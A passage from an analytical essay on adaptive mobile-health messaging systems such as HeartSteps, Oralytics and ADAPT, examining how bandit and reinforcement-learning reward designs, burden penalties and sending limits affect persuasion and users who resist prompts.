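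Dropout, defined as no upload in the last 30 days of the trial, was lowest in the adaptive group, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.15). In their closing discussion, Kaptein and van Halteren still credit adaptation with reducing dropout. The safest reading is that varying the emails may have helped, but the trial did not show any further benefit from learning which email to send to whom.

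The algorithm had little chance to show an advantage over random selection. Each person got nine reminders spread over four strategies, or about two of each. Telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one with the usual statistical confidence takes nearly 300 emails of each kind. A learning system can use weaker evidence than that, but choosing after two tries is close to guessing. The priors made this worse by assuming that persuasive emails would succeed about 50% of the time, roughly twice the rate that any group achieved. As a result, a strategy the system had just tried tended to look worse than the untried ones. For the first several emails, it would mostly have rotated through the strategies, much as the random group did.

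The analysis also provides little evidence about the most resistant customers, because it included only people who received at least three reminders. Anyone who ignored the first two and never came back received only two.

### When the best message on average backfires

No strategy was better than the others on average in the trial, but the model fitted the data significantly better once it allowed each strategy's effect to vary from person to person. Earlier laboratory work on consumers also found this variation. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) describes two experiments that exposed the same participants to influence strategies repeatedly to estimate each strategy's effect on each person. Strategies that worked on average had a negative estimated effect on many individuals. Kaptein and van Halteren, describing this work, report that appeals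 to authority can be counterproductive for up to 35% of people.

That figure is the best argument for profiling, because a designer who picks the message with the highest average effect may be pushing a third of users away from the goal. But estimates for single people are noisy, and some would come out negative by chance even if the strategy helped everyone a little. Kaptein and Eckles repeated the experiment over three weekly sessions and the differences between people persisted, so passing moods do not explain them. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences, which suggests that a system has to learn a person's sensitivities from her responses.

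It is less clear that matching messages to people works better than varying them. In *Persuasive Messages*, Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014) reanalysed a trial that used a questionnaire to find which persuasion principle each participant was most and least susceptible to. Participants logged their unhealthy snacks for a week, then received a daily persuasive text message for a second week. One group got messages that fitted their profile, one got messages that did not, and one got a random mix.

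| Messages | Unhealthy snacks per day before | During the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Non-fitting | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Random mix | 1.14 | 0.47 |

Non-fitting messages had no measurable effect, and the slight rise in snacking was well within chance, so it does not show that they backfired. Fitting messages cut snacking by 40% and the random mix cut it by 59%, but the difference was not significant. An earlier analysis of the same trial, in which Kaptein took part, concluded that fitting messages beat random ones. Mayer and colleagues used a model that allowed for different starting levels and kept only participants with at least two diary entries in each week. That left 55 of the original 112, with 16 to 21 in each group, so the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest advantage for either approach.

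They speculate that variety is the reason, because repeating even a well-chosen appeal may annoy or bore people. If so, a system that finds someone's best message and then sends nothing else would make that message less effective.

Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, designed an algorithm to address this worry while preparing for later HeartSteps studies. They show that, in a simple setting, some policy that always does the same thing in the same situation achieves the highest possible average reward. Such predictability risks habituation, so they subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy becomes too predictable. If suggestions make no difference to how much a resistant user walks, every policy earns the same reward before the penalty, so the best policy is to send a suggestion at random half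 the time. Randomizing is a sensible default for a researcher who has no evidence either way, but this user would keep getting suggestions at about half of all opportunities even after the system had correctly learned that they don't affect her.

### Learning from one person or from everyone

Each user provides little data, so designers have to choose between running a separate learner for each user, training one policy on everyone, and combining the two.

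A system that learns about each person separately learns slowly. A 90-day HeartSteps study has 450 decision points per person, but in a small pilot, Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020, *IntelligentPooling*) found that people were available at only about 23% of them. That leaves roughly 100 chances to learn about one person, whose step counts also vary for many reasons unrelated to the app.

With so little data, a learner's output can seem to reflect something about a person when it only reflects the learner's own random choices. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, checked for this in a HeartSteps trial that had run a separate learner on each user. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm forecast the same option as better at least 90% of the time. That option was sending a suggestion for 17 users and sending nothing for one. The researchers reran the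 algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the same users, in which suggestions had no effect. About a fifth of the reruns produced a count more extreme than 18.

No rerun produced as many as 17 users for whom sending a suggestion looked consistently better, so the algorithm had probably learned something real about people who benefit from suggestions. But every rerun produced more than one user for whom silence looked consistently better, so an apparent finding that a particular person is best left alone could easily be chance.

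A single policy shared by all users learns much faster because it learns from every user's responses. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) had to use one in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, a four-week study of daily exercise messages with 54 participants, mostly university students. Each day the app picked one of five methods of producing a message, so each person received only five or six messages from each method. The bandits chose among four techniques, including a warning about the costs of skipping a walk, and the researchers stopped at four because each additional technique would have required much more data. Users did not rate a language model's messages as more helpful when a bandit chose the technique than when the model did. But the bandit kept trying all four techniques, whereas the language models relied heavily on one.

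A shared policy can serve individuals poorly because it averages over people who differ. Tomkins and colleagues simulated users who could receive either an activity suggestion or a lighter prompt to break up sitting. Half the users benefited from the activity suggestion in 75% of situations, and the other half in only 25%. A shared policy treated the two groups almost the same, sending the suggestion to the first 49% of the time and to the second 46% of the time. With a separate learner for each user, those rates were 65% and 49%.

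Their own method, partial pooling, treats each person's responses as a population average plus a personal deviation. The algorithm estimates from the data how much people vary. If they all respond alike, it relies mostly on the average, and if they differ widely, it gives more weight to each person's own history. This works like the pull toward the average in the email system, except that the algorithm learns how strong the pull should be. In the same simulation, it sent the suggestion 59% and 36% of the time. Other health researchers have taken up the idea. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app trial whose model has both population-level and individual parameters, partly to keep it stable when data are scarce.

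Tomkins and colleagues tried partial pooling on ten people in a HeartSteps trial. In a week when one user rarely used the app, there was little evidence that suggestions helped her, but they seemed to help another user in the same situation. A shared policy might have sent the first user too many suggestions. With ten participants, the trial only illustrates the resistant user's problem, which is that she gets messages because they work on other people.

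A system can also learn from other people's data to send fewer suggestions. In another simulation, users grew tired of suggestions and began to respond negatively in their seventh week. Tomkins and colleagues added a term to their method for how long a person had been in the study, so it could apply what it learned from earlier users' fatigue to later users. By the tenth week of the last group to join, it was sending the suggestion 6% of the time, compared with 44% for the shared policy and 59% for separate learners, neither of which had that term.

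The choice also determines which weaknesses a system can exploit. A shared policy finds what works on most people. Suppose it has sent a guilt message 1,000 times with 300 successes. If one woman ignores the message four times, its estimated success rate falls only from 30.0% to 29.9%, so she keeps receiving it, even if she is in the minority it drives away. A shared policy that also uses measured traits can find the weaknesses of whole groups. The shared bandit in the study by Hofer and colleagues used each person's confidence in their ability to exercise and their tendency to compare themselves with others. A similar system, rewarded when people exercise, could learn that warnings work best on those who doubt themselves.

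A separate learner, trained only on one user's data, can find a pattern unique to her, such as that she gets up and walks when a message sent after nine in the evening mentions her children. But it has to experiment on her to find it, and about 100 noisy observations may not be enough. Partial pooling is faster because it starts with the appeals that move most people and uses her few observations to learn how she differs from them.

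## How the burden on the user enters the reward

Suppose a walking suggestion adds 50 steps to a rested user's next half hour, but 8 fewer for each suggestion she received in the last ten opportunities to send one. A contextual bandit sends a suggestion whenever the predicted immediate gain is positive. Its first seven suggestions add 50, 42, 34, 26, 18, 10 and 2 steps. It then pauses until another suggestion would add 2 steps. From then on, it sends seven suggestions in every eleven opportunities, each adding 2 steps, for a total of 14. A system that sent four in every eleven would gain 26 steps from each, or 104 in total.

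The bandit does worse because its reward leaves out how much each suggestion weakens the ones that follow. Data from the first HeartSteps trial suggest that this weakening does occur. Liao and colleagues found that after a run of recent suggestions, the next one had less effect and people's later step counts were lower.

In *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, Piette, Farris and colleagues (2014) simulated 60 patients who skipped their pills because they doubted that their illness was serious, worried about the drug, or forgot. A text message helped only if it addressed the patient's own reason. In one version, patients ignored messages that came too often. After 180 days, adherence was 56% or 57% with simple reminders, random messages or messages tailored by a survey, about where it had started. It reached 70% with a learning system that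 could also choose to send nothing.

Part of that advantage came from learning which message suited whom, since the system also beat survey tailoring by five points when nobody tuned out. It was a bandit too, so it assumed that a text affects only the day it arrives. But its data included whether it had sent a message on each of the previous two days, so it could learn that a third text in a row does little. Such a system can learn to stay silent when a message would achieve nothing, but it can't learn to give up a small gain today for a larger one tomorrow. A designer has to make it count the later loss when it decides whether to send a message.

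### A tally of recent prompts

The second version of HeartSteps does this with its running tally of recent prompts, which Liao and colleagues call the dosage. The tally, X, starts at zero, and the system updates it at every decision point:

X(t+1) = 0.95 × X(t) + 1, if the app has sent anything since the last decision point

X(t+1) = 0.95 × X(t), if it has not

The tally also includes the prompts the app sends to people who are sitting still. If the app sends a prompt at every decision point, the tally climbs toward 20, where the 5% it loses at each step equals the 1 it gains. If the app then stops sending prompts, the tally halves in about 13.5 decision points, or 2.7 days at five a day.

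The tally therefore reflects the past week or so. Under constant prompting, it reaches 19.4 after two weeks and 20 after twelve, so it is nearly the same for a user in her third week as for one who has used the app for twelve weeks. Tomkins and colleagues added a term for time in the study to their own method, and that term could account for the difference.

HeartSteps uses the tally twice. It is one of the facts from which the algorithm predicts how much a suggestion will add, so the algorithm can learn that suggestions work less well on someone who has just had several. The algorithm also uses it to estimate η (eta), the future reward lost by sending:

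η = γ × (future reward after sending nothing − future reward after sending)

Here γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A suggestion is worth sending only if its expected immediate gain exceeds η. HeartSteps uses Thompson sampling, so the probability that it sends a suggestion equals the probability, given the data so far, that the gain exceeds η. If η is zero, the algorithm becomes an ordinary bandit.

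Liao and colleagues deliberately base η on a crude model of the future. It assumes that a suggestion affects later rewards only by raising the tally, and that the user's location, recent activity and availability vary at random whatever the app does. Each night the algorithm works out how much reward the best sending plan could earn from each level of the tally, then compares the rewards with and without one more prompt. Because one person provides little data, it blends the result with an estimate from the first trial.

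### How far ahead to look

The size of the charge depends heavily on γ. Suppose each point on the tally costs the user 5 steps at every later decision point. One extra prompt raises the tally by 1, then 0.95, then about 0.90, and so on, which adds up to 20 points over time and a loss of 100 steps. With γ at 0.9, the later losses shrink so fast that the charge comes to only 31 steps. A suggestion expected to add 40 steps would go out under that charge, although it would cost the user more walking than it gained. (The real reward is the logarithm of the step count, and the real loss need not be constant, but the discount works the same way.)

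Liao and colleagues chose the discount factor γ by simulation. They built artificial users from the records of 37 people in the first trial, tried values from 0 to 0.95, and kept the value that produced the most total reward over 90 days. They chose 0.9 in all three rounds of this test. At five decisions a day, a reward one day away is then worth 59% of an immediate one, and a reward a week away is worth 2.5%.

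Such a short view performed best over 90 days because step counts are noisy. To value the distant future, an algorithm has to estimate many small effects from this erratic data, and Liao and colleagues note that discount factors near 1 tend to make learning slow and unstable. An algorithm that looks less far ahead learns sooner, though it is wrong about the future in a predictable way.

In simulation, the HeartSteps algorithm earned more total reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 artificial users. That supports the design as a whole, but the two algorithms also differed in how they modelled walking without a suggestion, so the comparison doesn't show how much η contributed.

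Liao and colleagues looked closely at two of the eight people in an early pilot. One of them, observed for 75 days, took fewer steps after decision points than before the suggestions began. The algorithm's estimate of what a suggestion added started above zero and fell below it, but the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Thompson sampling kept sending suggestions because an estimate slightly below zero, with wide uncertainty, still leaves a fair chance that they help. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too many suggestions for a three-month study, and proposed sending fewer when there is little evidence that they work.

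The other participant responded strongly, but the estimated response began to weaken around 10 July. The probability of sending a nudge didn't start to fall until around 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the burden penalty needed to adjust faster.

This kind of penalty has a deeper weakness with resistant users. Because η measures lost future steps, it can be large only for someone whose steps depend on the prompts. If nothing the app sends changes how much a woman walks, her expected gain and her penalty both shrink toward zero, and the decision depends on whether a noisy estimate falls above or below zero. The blended estimate from the first trial keeps some penalty in place for her, but that penalty comes from other people's data.

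### A charge measured in seconds of brushing

Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, includes a penalty for user burden in its reward. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with patients. In the main trial, 70 people each used the app for 70 days, along with an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing (*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, 2024). An hour before each of the two daily brushing times, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The messages are about winning a gift for oneself or a favourite charity, feedback on past brushing, or facts about oral health, and a user is very unlikely to get the same one twice (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, 2022).

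Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the planned reward. It starts with a score for each brushing session:

quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap stops the algorithm from earning more by getting people to overbrush, and a missed session scores zero. The algorithm then learns from a second number:

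reward = quality − cost

The cost applies only when the algorithm sends a message, and it has two parts:

- The first applies if the user's recent quality averages more than 111 seconds and she has received messages at more than 0.5 of recent decision points.
- The second applies if that share is above 0.8, however well she brushes.

Both averages cover the past 14 decision points, or one week, and give the latest ones more weight. The 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with sessions over 120 seconds counted as 120. Trella and colleagues planned to set each part of the cost at 100 seconds.

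Suppose two users have each received messages at 60% of recent decision points, or roughly eight messages a week. One averages 130 seconds of good brushing and the other averages 60.

| Recent share of messages | Cost of another message to the good brusher | Cost of another message to the poor brusher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 100 |

The design allows more messages to the user who brushes less. At a share of 0.6, another message to the good brusher has to add more than 100 seconds to be worth sending. She already averages 130 and the score is capped at 180, so a message can't raise her average by that much. Until the poor brusher is getting about eleven messages a week, another one adds no penalty, so any expected gain justifies sending it.

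Trella and colleagues did this because they believe someone who already brushes well will be annoyed sooner, and she also has less to gain. The extra messages may also help someone who keeps forgetting to brush, but the brushing record can't show whether a poor brusher is forgetting or doesn't want an app managing her teeth.

In practice, the two users would differ less sharply than the table suggests. The algorithm learns from rewards after the penalty for burden is subtracted, and fits them with a simple linear formula that includes recent brushing and recent messages. A linear formula can't reproduce a sudden jump at 0.5 or 0.8, so it spreads some of the penalty over users who haven't crossed a threshold. The algorithm also learns one formula for everyone, so the penalties triggered by some users influence the messages that others get.

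### Testing the charge against its own assumptions

Trella and colleagues expected too little data, and too much noise, to model how each message affects a user later, so they chose a simple bandit and let a penalty in the reward stand in for those later effects. They show why this works with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for sequential decisions, which implies that an action is worth taking if its immediate gain exceeds the resulting loss in the best achievable future reward. The HeartSteps algorithm estimates that loss each night, while the Oralytics designers fix it in advance, but both systems use this rule to decide whether to send a message.

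To set the two penalties, the researchers simulated trials with 72 users modelled on 13 people from an earlier brushing study. Nobody in that study had received messages, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond. In the simulation, too many messages made a user less responsive for at least a week. Depending on the version, the user's response fell to 80% of its former size, to 50%, or to zero. The algorithm with no penalty did worst in every version.

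That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated users tired of messages under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty: a message share above 0.5 for good brushers and above 0.8 for everyone. The test shows that a penalty helps when it matches the way people tire, but not whether real people tire that way. For the worst-off quarter of users, setting the first part of the penalty to zero worked best. They rarely brushed well enough to trigger that part, so it could do little for them directly.

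In their simulation, Trella and colleagues also assumed that a message could never make someone brush less at the next session, and that its only bad effect was a weaker response to later messages. They call the alternative unreasonable, which may be fair for a polite reminder about brushing. But the assumption excludes reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what one is told, which is one way a resistant user might respond.

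### A pressuring message that keeps working

In both designs, the penalty represents the user's reduced response to nudges. As long as she keeps complying, feeling annoyed, guilty or no longer free to decide for herself when to walk does not lower the reward.

Trella and colleagues chose the penalties in their reward by comparing total brushing quality over the whole study under different settings, without subtracting anything for burden. The penalty is there to get more brushing out of a simple algorithm. If annoyance had turned out not to affect brushing, the best penalty by this standard would have been zero.

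There are good reasons to measure burden by lost response. People who are tired of an app tend to stop responding to it, and a step counter or toothbrush can detect this without a survey. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many steps a moment of irritation is worth. The messages in HeartSteps and Oralytics are mild and easy to ignore, so lost response is probably a tolerable measure of how someone who dislikes them feels.

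The number of messages stops being a good measure of burden when ignoring a message becomes unpleasant. Suppose the walking app could choose between a polite suggestion, which adds 40 steps, and the message telling the woman that her children are counting on her, which adds 90. The HeartSteps tally rises by 1 whichever the app sends. If η, the charge per message, is worth 50 steps, the polite suggestion is no longer worth sending, but the guilt message still has a net gain of 40 steps. A flat charge per message therefore reduces the number of messages by removing the gentlest ones first.

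A more refined system could estimate a separate penalty for each kind of message, based on how much it reduces the user's later responses, and that could make things worse. People get used to polite suggestions and respond to them less, so the penalty for those would be high. If guilt kept working month after month, its penalty would be low, and the system would treat the guilt message as the less burdensome of the two.

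Giving future rewards more weight, with a larger γ, doesn't remove this problem. It would penalize messages more heavily if they wear out or drive people to ignore the app, but it would also give more credit to a message that keeps a person walking next month out of guilt. A longer horizon would protect the user only if pressure eventually stopped working, and the algorithm would have to keep pressing her for some time to find out.

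The burden penalty also doesn't account for users quitting. The HeartSteps model of the future has no state for a user who has deleted the app, and the simulated Oralytics users could lose interest in messages but never quit because of them.

### Judging a policy by how things end

Designers could instead reward something other than the next response. The method that Wolf and colleagues published in June 2026 evaluates each policy by a single outcome at the end of a study, such as whether people are smoking. It drops the discount factor, which they say is hard to set in mobile health because little evidence guides the choice.

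The method uses data from a finished micro-randomized trial. To estimate how a policy would have turned out, it averages final outcomes, giving more weight to participants whose prompts happened to resemble the ones that policy would have sent. Repeating this for a family of policies produces a curve, and the researchers look for its highest point while penalizing policies that almost always or almost never send prompts.

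The weights can become very uneven when there are many decisions. If a trial tosses a coin at each of 50 decision points to decide whether to send a prompt, and the policy being evaluated would send one 70% of the time, a participant who happened to get 35 prompts would count nearly 5,000 times as much as one who got 25. A handful of people could then decide the result. Wolf and colleagues steady the estimate by pulling a policy's early decisions toward the coin toss used in the trial. In their simulations, this reduced the error in almost every setting and often helped most when there were many decision points.

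The method was tested only on simulated data, with at most 50 decision points, whereas a 90-day HeartSteps study has 450. It produces one policy from a completed trial. The policy can respond to a user's current state, but unlike an adaptive assistant, it doesn't keep learning from her.

The main advantage of judging prompts by the final outcome is that researchers don't have to guess how prompts cause harm. If frequent prompts make people give up on an app and go back to smoking, the final outcome includes that loss. But it only includes harms that affect what the researchers chose to measure. If they measured only smoking at six months, a policy that shamed people into quitting would score well. The method would work just as well with a measure of how people felt about the programme, but the researchers would have to decide that this mattered and collect the data.

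### Rewarding how people feel about exercise

The ADAPT trial comes closer to making feelings the goal. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to start the trial in autumn 2026 and enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks. For half of them, a learning algorithm will decide twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether the HeartSteps app sends an activity suggestion.

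The reward is a weekly score of how the person feels about physical activity, including whether exercise leaves them exhausted or energized. The full version averages the answers to 12 questions, and in some weeks patients answer a shorter set of three. Liu and colleagues chose this score because people who enjoy activity are more likely to keep it up. The algorithm uses step counts only to help estimate the score.

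This reward could reflect some harm that a step count misses. If guilt got a patient out of the house but made her dread walking, her score would go down even though her steps went up. But the questions are about exercise, not how she feels about the app, so a patient who enjoys her walks but resents being told to take them could still give the highest possible answers.

ADAPT has a separate measure for the app, which Liu and colleagues call perceived utility. In their model, too many suggestions, or badly timed ones, lower perceived utility, which makes the patient feel worse about activity a week or more later. They estimate perceived utility from how many pages of the app she opens, whether she wears her Fitbit, whether she completes her daily check-ins, and the previous week's estimate. Daily check-ins carry the most weight. The weekly survey also asks her how useful and helpful the app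 is, but the formula gives those answers a weight of zero.

Liu and colleagues derived the zero weight on the ratings from data. They fitted the formula to the output of a larger model that did use the ratings, and found that the ratings added no information beyond the behavioural signals. Even so, the result measures engagement. A patient who fills in every check-in because she feels bad about skipping one would appear to find the app useful, even if she gave it the lowest rating every Sunday.

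The reward also includes perceived utility, but without making it a goal. Each week, the planned algorithm adds the new estimate, multiplied by γ, and subtracts the old one. Over many weeks these terms cancel, because each estimate added one week is subtracted the next. Researchers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, because it can speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the long run. So ADAPT, too, counts burden only through its later effect on the main score, which here measures feelings about exercise instead of steps.

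When a patient doesn't answer the survey for a week, the algorithm estimates how she feels from her previous score, her steps, and how pleasant she expects her next activity to be. If she also skips the daily questions, it has little but her steps to use. If the model links more steps to better feelings, a message that pressured her into walking would raise its estimate of how much she enjoyed the walk.

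Learning from a weekly score is also hard, because each score reflects twelve decisions. Liu and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated patients they built from the records of 28 people in an earlier trial. Here γ discounts rewards by the week, so a value of 0.9 gives weight to rewards months away, whereas in HeartSteps the same value covers a few days. A γ of 0.9 did better than 0.5, which gives almost no weight to anything more than two weeks away. But with the weekly score alone, the algorithm at 0.9 did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time, and adding perceived utility didn't change that.

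The only version that beat random sending divided the weekly score among the twelve decisions, using what happened after each one, including the steps in the next four hours. The improvement was small unless the simulated suggestions had a strong immediate effect. Liu and colleagues plan to use this version, so short-term responses will still guide the learning even though the goal is to change a feeling, which takes weeks.

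If designers want annoyance or guilt to count for its own sake, they have to measure it and give it a weight. A walking app could ask once a week how pushy its messages felt and subtract, say, 200 steps from the reward for each point on the scale. Step data can't show whether 200 is the right number, because it reflects how much walking the designers, or preferably the user, would give up to avoid the annoyance. The people most tired of the app are also the most likely to skip the question. If the system records a skipped answer as no annoyance, it will subtract nothing for messaging users who were too tired of the app to answer.

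## Limits on what the system may send, and when

Any reward leaves something out, so designers of health apps also set limits that apply however much reward a message promises. If a walking app expects 500 extra steps from a suggestion but the user seems to be driving, it sends nothing. Wolf and colleagues write this kind of rule as a switch, E, which the system sets to 1 or 0 before each decision:

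chance of sending = E × the chance under the learned policy

When E is 0, the chance of sending is 0, whatever the policy has learned.

Researchers set these limits mostly for safety, to reduce annoyance, or to help with data analysis, rather than to prevent manipulation. Several still make it harder to pressure users, but one guarantees that a person who never responds will keep getting messages.

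### Messages that people wrote in advance

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, can send only messages from a library that people wrote and reviewed before the trial. Carpenter, Greer and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Message Strategies to Engage Racial and Ethnic Minority Groups*, describe how they built it. They kept every message cheerful and under about 140 characters. Messages about brushing feedback had to leave the user a choice, so "consider viewing your brushing statistics" was acceptable and "you must check your brushing statistics now" was not.

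Dental residents and students commented on most of the drafts, and 150 online workers rated them. Dental patients, mostly from low-income minority groups, then scored messages from 1 ("do not like it") to 3 ("like it") in two video sessions, one with 13 people and one with seven. The average score was 2.63. The researchers rewrote the quarter of messages that scored below 2.5 and changed some of the app's replies in response to the patients' comments. One reply to a user with toothache began "We are sorry to hear this". The patients found this insincere, so the researchers changed it to "Tooth pain is never fun".

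With a library like this, the walking app could tell a woman that she was letting her children down only if somebody had written that message and others had approved it. But people can also write messages that apply pressure. Some Oralytics messages offer the user a 50-cent gift with no conditions, because people tend to return favours. Others offer 50 cents to a charity she has chosen, which Carpenter and colleagues expect to increase her "sense of indebtedness and obligation to reciprocate". Few people will feel deeply obliged by 50 cents, but someone who brushes because she feels she owes the app something is responding to mild pressure.

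The review was not set up to catch this. The online workers and the patients judged how much they liked each message, and the workers also judged its length, its grammar and whether someone would tap on it. Both groups judged each message on its own, but a message that seems friendly the first time may not after a user has ignored ten like it.

### An algorithm that cannot choose the words

The Oralytics algorithm decides only whether to send a message. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, a separate program then picks one of three categories with equal probability and draws a message from it at random. The algorithm therefore can't build a persuasion profile. Suppose one woman brushes longer after gift messages and ignores the rest. The algorithm could learn that messages help her a little on average and send more of them, but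 she would still ignore about two thirds of them.

The researchers had a scientific reason for this choice, since the trial's main question was whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with sending nothing. HeartSteps has the same two options. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* describes another trial with these options, LowSalt4Life 2, for people with high blood pressure. The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm decides whether to send a notification when a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, and its reward is whether the participant opens the app in the next 30 minutes.

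A study can also offer several kinds of message without letting an algorithm choose among them. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes HeartSteps II, a separate year-long study of overweight, inactive adults. Its morning messages either promote the benefits of being active or stress what activity helps to prevent, and they focus either on moving more or on sitting less. Each of the four combinations has a fixed 1 in 7 chance of being sent, and on the remaining mornings there is no message. An algorithm learns when to send walking suggestions, but it doesn't change these odds, so a participant who walked more after prevention messages than after the other kinds would not get more of them.

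### Moments when nothing goes out

In HeartSteps V2, users choose five times of day for possible suggestions, roughly two and a half hours apart, and Oralytics times its prompts to the brushing hours that users report. This timing is meant to reach people when they can act. It also prevents the algorithm from learning that a user gives in most easily at eleven at night, unless she has chosen a time near then. LowSalt4Life 2 lacks this protection because a reminder about salt is most useful in the shop.

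Researchers also define when a person is "unavailable", which means the system must not send anything. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) gives two typical reasons: a message could dangerously distract someone who is driving, and a person who got a message a few minutes ago should not have to deal with another. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that people in the first HeartSteps trial were also unavailable if they were offline, had been walking within 90 seconds of the decision point, or had switched the suggestions off.

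HeartSteps' snooze button comes closest to respecting a refusal, but it turned suggestions off only temporarily. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) write in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* that users could set the snooze after viewing a suggestion, and that suggestions resumed automatically when it ended. They considered the option critical to keeping participants engaged. A user who wanted no more suggestions would have had to view another one each time the snooze ended in order to set it again, or leave the study.

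Availability rules differ even between versions of the same app. In HeartSteps II, a user is unavailable for a walking suggestion if she has received another prompt or taken 250 steps in the past hour, has taken 2,000 steps in the past two hours, or has her phone offline. Driving is not on the list. The 2,000-step rule is meant to avoid annoying someone who has just finished a long walk.

HeartSteps II also limits how often it prompts people to get up and move, to an average of 2.5 times a day. Without this limit, the app could send too many prompts, because it checks every five minutes whether the person has been sitting too long. For someone with a desk job, this can create more than a hundred opportunities a day to send one.

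These rules can block most messages or only a few. People in the HeartSteps pilot were available at about 23% of decision points. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a trial for people with high blood pressure, participants were available at 81% of decision points and received about 0.8 notifications a day.

Apart from the off switch, the rules depend on what a person is doing, not on what she wants. Someone sitting at home still counts as available after ignoring forty suggestions. She may be available more often than a user who takes the advice, because people count as unavailable while they are walking.

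### A floor as well as a ceiling

HeartSteps V2 also limits the probability of sending a suggestion, a technique called clipping:

chance of sending = the learned chance, but never below 0.1 or above 0.8

The ceiling makes the algorithm skip at least one in five opportunities on average, however strong the evidence is that suggestions work on a user. With five opportunities a day, the user could still get all five suggestions on about a third of days.

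The floor has the opposite effect on someone who never responds. However strong the evidence that suggestions are useless to her, the algorithm keeps sending them at a tenth of opportunities. If she is always available, with five opportunities a day, she gets about 45 suggestions in 90 days (0.1 × 5 × 90), and only about one week in forty passes without any.

MiWaves, an app for cannabis users aged 18 to 25, has a higher minimum probability of sending a message. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the app's algorithm, gives the limits as 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows how many messages a person would get on average if the probability stayed at either limit throughout.

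| Trial | Chances to send | Messages at the floor | Messages at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2, user always available | 450 | 45 | 360 |
| HeartSteps V2, user available 23% of the time | about 104 | 10 | 83 |
| MiWaves | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Liao and colleagues justify clipping in HeartSteps V2 by the need for exploration and later analysis, not by the user's comfort. After a trial, researchers may want to reweight the data to estimate how a different policy would have done. If they weight by 1 divided by the probability, a suggestion sent with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 10, but one sent with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so a single unusual walk could determine the result. If the algorithm never sends suggestions in some situation, researchers can't learn from the data what effect suggestions would have had in that situation.

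Exploration is easier to justify as a benefit to the user, because people change. Someone who ignored suggestions in March because of a sprained ankle might welcome them in May, but an algorithm that had stopped sending them would never detect the change. That is a reason to check occasionally, but asking her once a month would take far fewer messages than the floor does.

Liu and colleagues plan to clip the probabilities in the ADAPT trial too, for the same two reasons. LowSalt4Life 2 even fixes the probability for the first two months, when everyone in the notification group has an 80% chance of getting a notification on each arrival at a shop or restaurant. The researchers expected two to four such arrivals a week, so a person who wanted no notifications would get roughly 14 to 28 before the algorithm first adjusted to anyone's responses.

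### Learning under fixed rules

In the main Oralytics trial, researchers ran a learning algorithm on patients without being able to adjust it partway through. The trial enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024, a few more than planned, but an engineering error made seven people's data unusable.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register such trials publicly. Trella and colleagues treat the algorithm as part of the registered treatment, because if they changed it mid-trial, other scientists couldn't tell which treatment the participants had received. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* calls such design choices a "one-way door" for this reason, and recommends testing algorithms on varied simulated users before a trial starts. Preregistration is meant to make results replicable, but it also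 stops a team disappointed with the brushing data from adding sharper messages or weakening the penalty for burden. The drawback is that the team can't easily soften the messages either if they turn out to annoy people.

The algorithm updates its policy every Sunday morning, using the data of everyone who has joined so far, and applies the same policy to all of them. A user's recent brushing and messages still affect her own chance of getting a prompt. But ignoring a message on Monday can't change how the algorithm weighs that information until the next Sunday, and then her record is only one of many. Such a system could not easily escalate against one person within a week.

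The researchers also wrote fallback procedures in case the software fails. Every morning the system prepares a schedule of each person's prompts for the next 70 days, and the phone saves it.

- If the phone doesn't receive a new schedule, it uses the last one it saved.
- If the system can't build a schedule, it decides each prompt by a coin toss.
- If data are missing or garbled, the system stores them but doesn't learn from them.

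The team needed all three. The algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people in November and 24 in January. The phones kept working from their saved schedules.

These procedures keep sending prompts because the researchers considered it critical that everyone get at least some. If a user loses interest and stops opening the app, her phone can't collect a new schedule and keeps following the old one. That schedule uses the learned policy to decide when to send prompts for the first two weeks, then decides by coin toss. Someone who last opened the app on day 10 would get about 47 prompts between day 24 and day 70, even if the algorithm had meanwhile learned that prompts don't help people like her.

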